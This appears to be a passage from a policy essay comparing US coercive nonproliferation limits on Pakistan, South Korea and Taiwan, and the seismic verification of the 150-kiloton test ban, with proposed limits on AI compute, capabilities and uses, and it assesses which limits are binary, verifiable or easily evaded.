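Zia replied on 7 November. He congratulated Reagan on his re-election, denied intending to make a bomb, and promised to do nothing that would embarrass the administration. He did not mention 5 percent. Staff at the National Security Council were disappointed and wanted limits that the United States could verify, but a senior State Department official, Michael Armacost, thought the existing promise was good enough. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it would sell Pakistan 500 air-to-air missiles.

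### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

Congress added its own limit in 1985. Senator John Glenn wanted aid to depend on the president certifying that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear weapon nor was developing one, which no president could honestly have certified. The White House supported a weaker text, the Pressler amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler. It required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Perkovich describes the amendment as a way for the administration to deflect Congress from serious sanctions.

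In a June 1986 memo, Adelman told the White House that Zia's pledge on enrichment "has been violated" and that Pakistan now had enough highly enriched uranium for one or more bombs. American officials had confronted Zia in April, but he had denied everything and production had continued. The 5 percent limit had therefore lasted nineteen months at most.

According to the memo, the possession limit was also less sharp than it looked, because the government had defined possession to include having all the parts needed to assemble a device "in a short period of time". Whether Pakistan possessed a bomb therefore depended on how many of the parts it had and what counted as a short period. Adelman did not see how his agency could make a convincing case for certifying. A State Department briefing book from the following month estimated that Kahuta, at full capacity, could supply several bombs a year,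 yet concluded that Pakistan "does not possess a device". Reagan signed the certificate that autumn.

Adelman himself proposed a small penalty of the kind Schelling recommended. The president would order a review, to finish by 30 September, and halt all military sales until then. Adelman expected Zia to stop making highly enriched uranium if he had to choose between that and American aid, partly because the aid was worth so much to him and partly because he already had some bomb-grade material. But Adelman admitted that Zia might refuse. He thought Washington would then probably have to back down, because he assumed it would not want to end aid and damage its position in Afghanistan. A threat that Washington would probably abandon was not very believable, and the administration did not try it. When Pakistan's prime minister visited in July, American officials urged "restraint", and he publicly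 reaffirmed the 5 percent limit.

In July 1987 American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy supplies for Kahuta. The case was public, and it gave the United States a chance to punish Pakistan under a second law from 1985. The Solarz amendment cut off aid to countries that smuggled nuclear equipment out of the United States, unless the president waived the cutoff. According to documents in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Adelman wanted to apply the law, and George Shultz, who had succeeded Haig, recommended in November that Reagan certify Pakistan again.

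Congress let the five-year suspension of the Symington amendment expire, and new aid stopped for about six weeks. In January 1988 Reagan approved $480 million in aid for the year. MERIP reported that Congress agreed because talks on a Soviet withdrawal had reached a delicate stage, not because it believed Pakistan had slowed its nuclear program. Congress then renewed the suspension for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had requested.

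The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan that autumn, but in October 1990 he could no longer do so. Aid and arms sales stopped (Congressional Research Service, 2001). Pressler (1995) told the Senate that 28 fighter aircraft Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered. Despite the cutoff, Washington still allowed some private commercial sales of military equipment.

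### Which limits held

| Limit | Year | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1982 | Explicit cutoff | Held until May 1998 |
| No assembled device | 1982 | Explicit cutoff | Probably held through the 1980s, with the parts kept separate |
| No unsafeguarded reprocessing | 1982 | Explicit cutoff | Held through the 1980s |
| No violation of safeguards | 1982 | Explicit cutoff | No proven violation in the 1980s |
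| No transfer of technology | 1982 | Explicit cutoff | Broken from about 1987, in Khan's sales abroad |
| No enrichment above 5 percent | 1984 | Implied cutoff | Broken by April 1986; no penalty |
| No possession of a device | 1985 | Cutoff by law without a yearly certificate | In doubt from 1986; enforced in 1990 |

The table supports premise 5 less strongly than it first appears to. Four of the sharp limits held for years and the only percentage failed almost at once, but the limits that held were also the ones Pakistan had least reason to break. It could not do much reprocessing outside safeguards, because the spent fuel from its power reactor was under inspection and it had no other reactor large enough to supply a bomb programme until 1998. It could keep a bomb in pieces and assemble it in a crisis. It also did not badly need a test. An official's 1985 comments on a State Department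 paper, published by Burr, report a view among Energy Department experts that Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its design without one. In the inequality, *b* was small for all of these limits, so even a weak threat might have been enough. The gain from enriching above 5 percent was large, because Pakistan's route to a bomb depended on it.

The ban on transfers was sharp too, and it failed. Khan's network began selling centrifuge technology to Iran around 1987 and later supplied Libya and North Korea. How much Pakistan's government knew is still unclear. A later Congressional Research Service report examines how the sales escaped detection. A lawyer could also argue that centrifuges are not technology for a nuclear "device". In Altman's scheme the limit was therefore both imprecise and hard to verify, and a total ban does little good if the patron doesn't find out about the first sale.

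### Was it the number or the war?

Altman and Miller argue that the 5 percent limit failed because it was arbitrary. Nothing special happens at 5 percent, so a breach did not seem worth a break with Pakistan. A detail in the declassified papers supports this reading. In November 1984, two months after the letter, the National Security Council memo on Zia's reply gave the limit as 3 percent, as did a handwritten note on it by the deputy national security adviser, John Poindexter. Officials would have been very unlikely to misstate the ban on testing.

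But Pakistan went far beyond the 5 percent limit and made bomb-grade uranium. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), uranium enriched above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses. A 20 percent limit would therefore have been easier to defend, but Pakistan would have broken that too. The arbitrariness of the 5 percent limit could explain why Washington would overlook a small excess, but not why it overlooked enough material for a bomb. Pakistan's case also doesn't test what premise 5 says about small breaches.

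The other explanation is that Washington needed Pakistan for the war and would not have enforced any limit while the war lasted. In September 1985, CIA analysts expected that if Washington cut off aid over the nuclear programme, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up work on the bomb. They thought he might even fall from power. In the earlier notation, a patron punishes if *h* + *v* > *c*. Here *c* included the damage to the war effort. The harm prevented, *h*, might have been negative, because a cutoff would have hastened the bomb. If so, the only reason left to punish was *v*, the value of keeping a reputation for carrying out threats, which was the argument Adelman kept making.

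The possession limit is the best evidence for this explanation. It was sharp and written into law, yet presidents avoided enforcing it by certifying Pakistan's compliance until the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. The 1979 aid cutoff also fits, since Washington enforced a limit on enrichment before it needed Pakistan for the war.

Certification did not end as soon as the Soviets withdrew, since Bush signed one more certificate afterward. Pakistan's nuclear program had also advanced by 1990, when American officials reportedly concluded that it had resumed making highly enriched uranium after a pause in 1989 and was shaping it into bomb cores. The Soviet withdrawal and Pakistan's nuclear progress both made a certificate harder to sign, but the record does not show how much each contributed.

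The war also cannot explain by itself why Pakistan broke one limit and kept another, because it gave Washington the same reason to be lenient about both. Unlike enrichment, a test was an all-or-nothing event that everyone would have known about. It was also less useful to Pakistan, and Congress had threatened to end aid over it. The publicity may have mattered most. American officials knew about the uranium from secret intelligence, which let them keep quiet and continue the aid. Zia seems to have understood this, since he repeatedly promised not to embarrass the president. In April 1987 Assistant Secretary of State Richard Murphy worried that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross without "blatantly violating" that pledge. In practice, Washington enforced something closer to "do not let this become public" than to any limit in Reagan's letters. That resembles its understanding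 with Israel, and it was a salient line of a sort.

It is unclear whether a credible threat would have stopped the enrichment. Perkovich thinks Pakistan was so fixated on India that no pressure or guarantee could have ended its desire for a bomb, and that blocking its supplies would have required help from China, which was assisting the programme. Adelman sought only a halt in the production of bomb-grade uranium, and later events give him some support. In early 1992, more than a year after the cutoff took effect, Pakistan's foreign secretary said publicly that the country had the components of a bomb but had frozen its production of highly enriched uranium. Pakistan stopped further production but kept what it had already made.

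### South Korea and Taiwan

Other client states gave way when Washington demanded that they do without a particular building. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller 2015) compares Pakistan, Israel and South Africa, which Washington failed to keep from getting nuclear weapons, with Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany, which it went to great lengths to stop. Rabinowitz and Miller argue that after Washington's earlier efforts failed with the first three, it bargained for less, such as no test, no public declaration and no transfers. Most of the limits Reagan set for Pakistan in 1982 were of this kind. Washington intervened with South Korea and Taiwan before it had to settle for such limits.

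South Korea began weapons work after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. It arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. American officials learned of its plans in 1974 and spent most of 1975 demanding that it cancel the purchase. They threatened to hold up an American loan for South Korea's second nuclear power station and warned that the wider security relationship was at stake. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and dropped the French plant in January 1976.

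South Korea kept its power stations and, with American permission, continued to learn how to make reactor fuel. It also kept some of its interest in a bomb. Lanoszka describes a meeting in 1977, when President Carter was planning to withdraw the remaining American ground troops. A South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could solve the problem by giving South Korea the same nuclear protection as Japan. South Korea already had that protection, and American nuclear weapons were stationed on its soil. The secret plutonium experiment of 1982, six years after the cancellation, produced less than a gram, whereas a working reprocessing plant could have produced kilograms.

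Taiwan had more to give up. It had run a Canadian research reactor since 1973, of the same general type as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion, and it had a small reprocessing laboratory. In September 1976, under American pressure, it promised not to reprocess. American inspectors were dissatisfied with what they found in 1977, so Washington demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and shut down the reactor until the two governments agreed on how to run it. Washington threatened to end nuclear cooperation if Taiwan refused. Taiwan was building a series of American-designed power stations that needed American fuel, and by the mid-1980s these stations supplied about half its electricity.

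Taiwan complied, and the reactor later restarted under tighter controls. In the 1980s Taiwanese scientists secretly began building another plutonium separation facility. The United States learned of it from its informant at the research institute. In 1988 it made Taiwan stop the work, shut the reactor permanently and give up the reactor's heavy water, but the power stations kept running.

Both clients still wanted a nuclear option, and both broke their promises. The demands still worked better than the 5 percent limit, probably in part because a ban on a plant requires no measurement and a plant takes years to build.

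The threat was also different, because Washington could withhold a loan or a fuel shipment from other states without serious harm to itself. In Pakistan's case, it mostly debated whether to end a multi-billion-dollar programme on which its own war effort relied. Lanoszka adds that the state of South Korea's nuclear programme made it an easy target when Washington wanted to demonstrate its commitment to non-proliferation.

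Given these differences, it is risky to attribute the outcome to the form of the demand alone. Pakistan had also faced demands about buildings before the war in Afghanistan began. It would not give up the French reprocessing plant, even in exchange for 110 aircraft, and lost it only because France backed out. It then built a plant at Kahuta with stolen designs and parts from many small suppliers. Washington therefore had no single seller to press, and the 1979 cutoff took away very little that Pakistan needed.

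## What a limit on AI would measure

Washington could demand that Taiwan have no reprocessing laboratory, because Taiwan could run its power stations without one. A patron could hardly demand that a client have no AI, because hospitals, banks and armies in both countries use it. AI's wide use is a common objection to borrowing nuclear rules for it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear governance, and notes critics' complaint that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy.

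A patron would therefore have to restrict some part of AI. According to Premise 3, any such limit would be a matter of degree. Governments and researchers have so far tried to limit the compute that goes into a system, what the system can do, and what people use it for.

### Compute

European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in the same class because of what it can do. Both rules appear in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, as of July 2026. A lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a higher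 threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Developers may legally cross either threshold, but doing so brings duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. They break the law only if they neglect those duties.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ceiling. Its drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks) with current methods would lead to human extinction.

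| Rule | Compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties to assess and reduce risks |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Public reports, and a published safety plan from the largest companies |
| Draft agreement | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing |
| Draft agreement, further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
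| Draft agreement, any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

The draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, and perhaps half that in practice. A developer with a secret cluster of that size could pass 10²² FLOP in a week or two, but would need two to four years to reach 10²⁴.

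None of these numbers marks a known danger. A power of ten is a more obvious choice for a limit than the numbers around it, but no one power is more obvious than another, and the three texts use three different ones. In a shorter version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set the ceiling low. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took about four and five times as much compute to train as the draft would allow.

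Harm may still jump at some point that nobody can locate. The draft's caps are partly meant to stop a developer from crossing such a point by accident. The size of a breach still matters to a patron, as premise 3 requires, because the risk of crossing the point rises gradually with the size of the breach. Suppose the point lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP and is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten in that range. A run 5 percent over a cap of 10²⁴ then has about a 0.5 percent chance of crossing it, and a run ten times the cap has a 25 percent chance.

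But it matters less to a patron that expects a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a bomb harmed the patron by 100 and a cutoff harmed it by 40. If the cliff also caused a harm of 100, the 5 percent excess would add an expected harm of about 0.5, and the patron would overlook it. If the cliff caused a harm of 10,000, the expected harm would be 53, which is more than the harm from a cutoff, so even this small breach would justify one. A government that shared the drafters' fears could therefore treat 10²⁴ as an almost binary limit, while one that expected ordinary accidents would treat it as negotiable. Lebovic found the same split over Iran's centrifuges.

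### Why a fixed number drifts

Eight kilograms of plutonium are about as useful for a bomb today as they were in 1970, but a fixed amount of compute produces a better AI system every year because researchers find more efficient ways to train models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

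If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of eight in two years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow systems as capable as those that once took 8 × 10²⁴. With a halving time of five months the factor is about 28, and with fourteen months it is a little over three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, used a wide range of tests and estimated faster progress than earlier work, though broadly in line with it. AI systems now do part of the research that lowers the compute requirement, so the halving time may be shorter than eight months in the years ahead.

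To keep the same abilities out of reach, a patron would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 1.25 × 10²³ within two years. That would help contain the danger, but it would weaken the assurance that a coercive threat needs. A client that had built its industry around the old cap would find that runs it had been allowed to do were now breaches. It might conclude, as Saddam Hussein did about sanctions, that no level of compliance would satisfy the other side, and *r* in the inequality would rise.

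Lawmakers have mostly worried that a fixed compute threshold will become too low. Compute for the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate the largest runs grow sixteenfold in two years, and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Ansari cites advice to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced developers has to rise as their training runs grow, but a ceiling meant to hold back an ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to reach.

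All three texts provide for changes to their thresholds. The European Commission must amend its threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change the ceilings immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would each hold a veto on that council. If both had to agree to every change, the cap could easily fall behind technical progress.

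Counting money instead of operations doesn't solve this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted more models without any vote to loosen the law.

### Splitting a run, and moving compute into use

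A ceiling on training runs also depends on what counts as one run. A developer can train a model, stop, and then train it further. The European and Californian thresholds account for this by adding up the compute used in each stage. SB 53 explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

The draft agreement sets a separate, lower ceiling for post-training, banning "any post-training run" above 10²³ FLOP, but it has no rule for adding successive runs together. On that wording, a developer could put a model through ten rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP and use nine times the ceiling. Inspectors would have to approve each round, so they could object. To avoid inspection, the developer would have to keep every round below 10²² FLOP and would need more than ninety rounds to do the same amount of training. Lowering the reporting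 threshold makes it more laborious to split up training this way, which is probably a better defence than trying to define a run perfectly.

Developers can also divide a training run across sites. The chips in a run have to exchange results constantly, which used to tie a large run to one site, but newer methods need less traffic. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one cloud company could spread its work over several companies or countries. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of someone else's large one. The small model then gains abilities that the developer's own compute total does not reflect.

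The hardest gap to close is the computation spent running a model after it is trained. Many current systems work through a problem at length before they answer, and do better the longer they work. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. If it goes through 10,000 tokens per answer, a billion answers take 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is twice what the draft would allow for training the model, and none of it would count toward a training ceiling. A client held to a small model could therefore make up part of the difference by running it for longer, and could also run many copies at once.

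A limit on chips would cover both training and use, since both need chips. But it would restrict a hospital's AI system as well as a weapons laboratory's, and drafters disagree about where to set it as much as they do about the limit for training runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. The draft agreement's 16-chip limit is more than 6,000 times lower.

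### Capability

People fear what AI systems can do, and compute is only a stand-in for that. The draft's commentary acknowledges that it would be preferable to "limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". The draft limits compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Under a capability limit, a breach would therefore often become apparent only after the developer had committed it.

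If a patron forbade systems that can design a dangerous pathogen, testers would usually get a success rate rather than a yes-or-no answer. If a system completes one difficult step in 3 percent of attempts, a tester may well report that the system can't do it. Someone who tries a hundred times has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, though they still have to recognise which one worked. Better tools or instructions can raise the rate without any change to the model. The patron would have to choose a success rate, a number of attempts and a set of tools, and the client could dispute each choice.

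SB 53 leaves most of this to the companies by requiring large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law does quantify the harm it is concerned with, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This line is also arbitrary, because the harm does not change in kind at the fiftieth victim.

A patron could limit an AI's general ability instead of one dangerous skill. It could set a series of limits and require a developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The patron would then need a way to measure general ability, and one candidate is perplexity.

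Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had been given probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity would mean better prediction.

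Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that testers can compute easily and that has long improved along with general ability. It also tracks gains from better algorithms, which a compute cap misses. But no perplexity value marks the point where a system becomes dangerous, and perplexity is an odd measure of distance from human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports that even quite small models beat people at predicting the next token. The limits would have to rest on a further judgement about which perplexity values correspond to which abilities.

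Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable, such as whether it can finish a long task. A limit on perplexity would probably push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its product without breaking the rule. In the terms used for red lines, the limit is both arbitrary and incomplete. A client that wanted to look less capable to its patron could also train its model to predict the test passages slightly worse.

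### Use

Limits on use vary most in form. The retired American general Jack Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. This limit is easy for everybody to understand because it permits no such use at all.

The pledge also shows that a sharply worded ban can be weak in every other way. Neither government had much reason to break it, because neither leader was likely to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. So *b* was small, as it was for most of the limits Pakistan kept in the 1980s. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warns that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. The pledge barely covers the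 AI that advises the human. A president with six minutes to act on a computer's warning still makes the decision, at least formally. And Lin (2025) thinks limits on AI in nuclear forces would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections.

A limit on how much AI research AI itself may do is very different. The fear is that AI systems that improve their successors could speed up progress until people lost control of it. A patron can't demand a total ban, because engineers everywhere already write code with AI. It would have to allow some share, which could be measured in lines of code, hours of work or decisions about which experiment to run.

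The share may also be a misleading guide to the danger. If AI does a share *s* of the research in almost no time, progress is limited only by the part people do, and research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

| Share done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the automated share of research from 90 to 99 percent would add far more speed than all the earlier increases combined. Real laboratories would gain less, because they also wait for chips and for experiments to finish. Still, the harm is concentrated near the top of the scale, which makes "no research without people" a more natural limit than any percentage. However, a client could meet that limit by employing one person to approve the AI's work without reviewing it.

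### Demanding "none" of something narrower

The case against premise 3 is that a patron can set a binary target by banning one AI system or use rather than all AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, 2022) offers some historical support for this approach. It compared past attempts to restrict weapons and found that complete bans tended to do better than rules permitting a weapon in some circumstances. For instance, rules agreed in the 1930s let submarines sink merchant ships only after putting the crews somewhere safe, and those rules collapsed in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI would be infeasible, so their advice points to complete bans on particular systems or uses.

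The table judges several candidates by the four weaknesses of red lines.

| Demand | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | No | Yes: nobody agrees on a test for it | Largely, until someone has built it | Yes: it permits everything just short of it |
| No self-improving AI | No | Yes: AI already helps to build AI | Largely: the work looks like ordinary programming | Yes: people can still make the advances |
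| No undeclared data centre | Only in the minimum size | Slightly | For small or hidden sites | Yes: the owner can misuse a declared one |
| No unlicensed advanced chips | Only in the definition of "advanced" | Slightly | In part, because of smuggling | Yes: a client can rent chips abroad or use more of a weaker kind |
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Slightly: what counts as one run? | In part | Yes: better algorithms and longer use |

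A ban on superintelligence most resembles "no bomb". Both targets are salient, but they draw the line at the very end of development. The ban is also less well defined, because superintelligence has no equivalent of the physical test for a bomb. The draft agreement defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which inspectors could not safely confirm by experiment.

Under the draft, any AI development that exceeds its limits without the technical body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A client caught training at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could not argue that its system was harmless. Netanyahu's line for Iran worked the same way, by treating enough enriched uranium as equivalent to a bomb. The presumption makes the rule binary in law, but officials still have to decide whether a small excess justifies a cutoff, knowing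 that it was probably not an attempt to create superintelligence.

American legislators have tried drawing the line earlier. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law, and it would bind companies in the United States rather than client states, but a patron could borrow its definitions. The magazine Reason objected to the bill in a November article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. If that is right, the precursor traits are a poor equivalent of Taiwan's reprocessing laboratory, because millions of people already use products that have such traits to some degree, such as acting without supervision. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better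 AI, which has the problem of shares described above.

The more promising demands concern permission, so the size of a data centre matters less than whether the client declares it. A client could comply while running a declared data centre with 50,000 chips, but would be in breach if it hid one with 50. Such demands also help the patron interpret small steps that have a good civilian explanation. An innocent client has little reason to conceal a building full of chips, so discovering a hidden one would raise the patron's suspicions a great deal, even if the chips could do little harm.

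Licensing has a similar effect on chips. Each chip is either licensed or not, though a patron would be unlikely to break with a client over a dozen unlicensed ones. Both demands also require somebody to choose a size or speed below which the rule does not apply. The draft's limit of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 to reach in 2025, and a university department could exceed it by accident. The limit is as arbitrary as Pakistan's 5 percent, but it only determines who has to declare, and a client near it can protect itself by declaring anyway.

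Premise 3 is therefore too strong. A patron could plausibly demand that a client have none of certain things in AI. But the demands closest to what people fear are the vaguest, and the clearest ones still allow a client to do dangerous things at a declared site. A patron would probably have to combine a ban on secrecy with graded limits on declared activity, much as the NPT combines a duty to declare nuclear material with limits negotiated separately for countries like Japan and Iran.

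### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Proposals like the draft agreement draw heavily on nuclear history, and some nuclear specialists think they do so carelessly. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes AI writers for moving freely between two kinds of verification. In the first, international inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear industry is civilian. In the second, rival states check each other's compliance with the terms of an arms control treaty, which may be a numerical limit.

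The distinction weakens some of the draft's precedents as evidence about patrons and clients. Its commentary cites three treaties to show that governments accept numerical caps: the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the 1922 Washington naval treaty. These treaties were between powers that could each answer a breach by building or testing more. That penalty is graduated, and it does much less harm to the side imposing it than breaking an alliance would. A patron whose client exceeds a compute cap can't usefully respond by exceeding it too.

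The naval treaty's 10,000-ton limit on cruisers was arbitrary, and navies that had been content with smaller ships began building right up to it. Italy built cruisers more than a thousand tons over the limit and suffered no penalty.

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), Christopher LaRoche and Panda raise the broader objection that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Once a developer has released a model openly, nobody can recall it. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda concluded that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks for it.

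The harm from AI may also build up gradually. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares it to nuclear winter, a chain of uncertain effects, rather than to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, and warns against all-or-nothing thinking. If most of the harm is gradual, a binary target would suit the danger badly even where a patron could enforce one. Hatz responds to objections of this kind by arguing that a comparison can be useful because of the differences, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

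Public release is AI's nearest equivalent to a nuclear test, although LaRoche and Panda consider it the feature of AI least like nuclear weapons. When a developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them, and everyone can see that it has happened. A patron could tell a client not to publish any model above a certain ability, and publication is close to all or nothing. The patron would still have to specify which models it meant, because people release small, harmless ones every day. As with a test, the patron would learn of a breach for certain only when a cutoff could no longer undo it.

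## Whether a breach of an AI limit could be detected

Most breaches of an AI limit would happen out of sight in a data centre, so a patron would have to measure or inspect to find them. Premise 4 is that such breaches are harder to find than breaches of the nuclear demand. The closest nuclear precedent is the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test weapons above 150 kilotons underground from 31 March 1976. The two were rivals and neither depended on the other, so the treaty is evidence about measuring a breach but not about dependence.

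### The 150-kiloton limit

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was arbitrary. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

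An underground explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away record the waves. Analysts measure the height of the first waves, correct it for distance and take the logarithm, which gives a magnitude *M*. They then convert the magnitude into a yield of *q* kilotons with the formula

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

The constants *A* and *B* come from earlier explosions of known yield, and the correction allows for differences in the rock. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The American constants were secret, but if *B* is 0.75, close to published estimates, a correction that is 0.1 too low makes a 150-kiloton test look like 204 kilotons.

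The correction was too low. The Americans had fitted their formula mostly to tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The United States knew about the problem from its own 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, which the Nevada formula estimated at 300 kilotons. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force agreed that Soviet readings needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The US government then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout most of the 1980s. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributes these accusations to the failure to account for geology.

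Even with the right correction, readings scatter, so a country that often tests at the limit will produce some readings above it. Officials described the method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the accusations and found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests did too when analysts measured them the same way.

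By contrast, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported critics' view that an error of a factor of two made the treaty basically unverifiable. Van der Vink and Paine thought that officials who wanted to keep testing were exaggerating the error to delay a complete ban. They were not neutral either, since Van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But the administration supplied no technical evidence against the study when a congressional committee asked for it.

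### Where to set the alarm

A government that relies on such readings has to decide how high a reading must be before it makes an accusation. It could raise a false alarm by accusing a party that complied, or it could miss a breach. The table shows how often a single test would set off an alarm if the measurement error is a factor of two and has no bias.

| Actual yield | Alarm at 150 | Alarm at 200 | Alarm at 300 |
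|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kilotons (permitted) | 26% | 7% | Under 1% |
| 150 kilotons (permitted) | 50% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 200 kilotons (breach) | 79% | 50% | 13% |
| 300 kilotons (breach) | 97.5% | 87% | 50% |

An alarm set at the 150-kiloton limit goes off for half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons, which the limit allows. Setting the alarm at 300 kilotons leaves almost no false alarms of this kind, but it then misses half of all tests at 300 kilotons and seven in eight at 200.

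Missed breaches lower *p* and false alarms raise *r*, so either error would reduce the leverage of a patron using the same instruments on a client. Suppose the patron's support is worth 100 to the client, and the patron would act on half of its alarms, true or false. For a client choosing between 150 and 300 kilotons, the right-hand side is about 24 with the alarm set at 150, 33 at 200, and 24 at 300. If the larger test is worth 30 to the client, only the alarm at 200 deters it.

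No alarm threshold works well for small breaches. Wherever the patron sets it, a test at 165 kilotons is at most 11 percentage points more likely to trigger the alarm than a test at 150, and the right-hand side is about 5. The gain from the extra 15 kilotons may be just as small. Still, a graded limit is harder to police than a ban for this reason alone, since a breach of a test ban only has to be distinguished from an earthquake or from no event at all.

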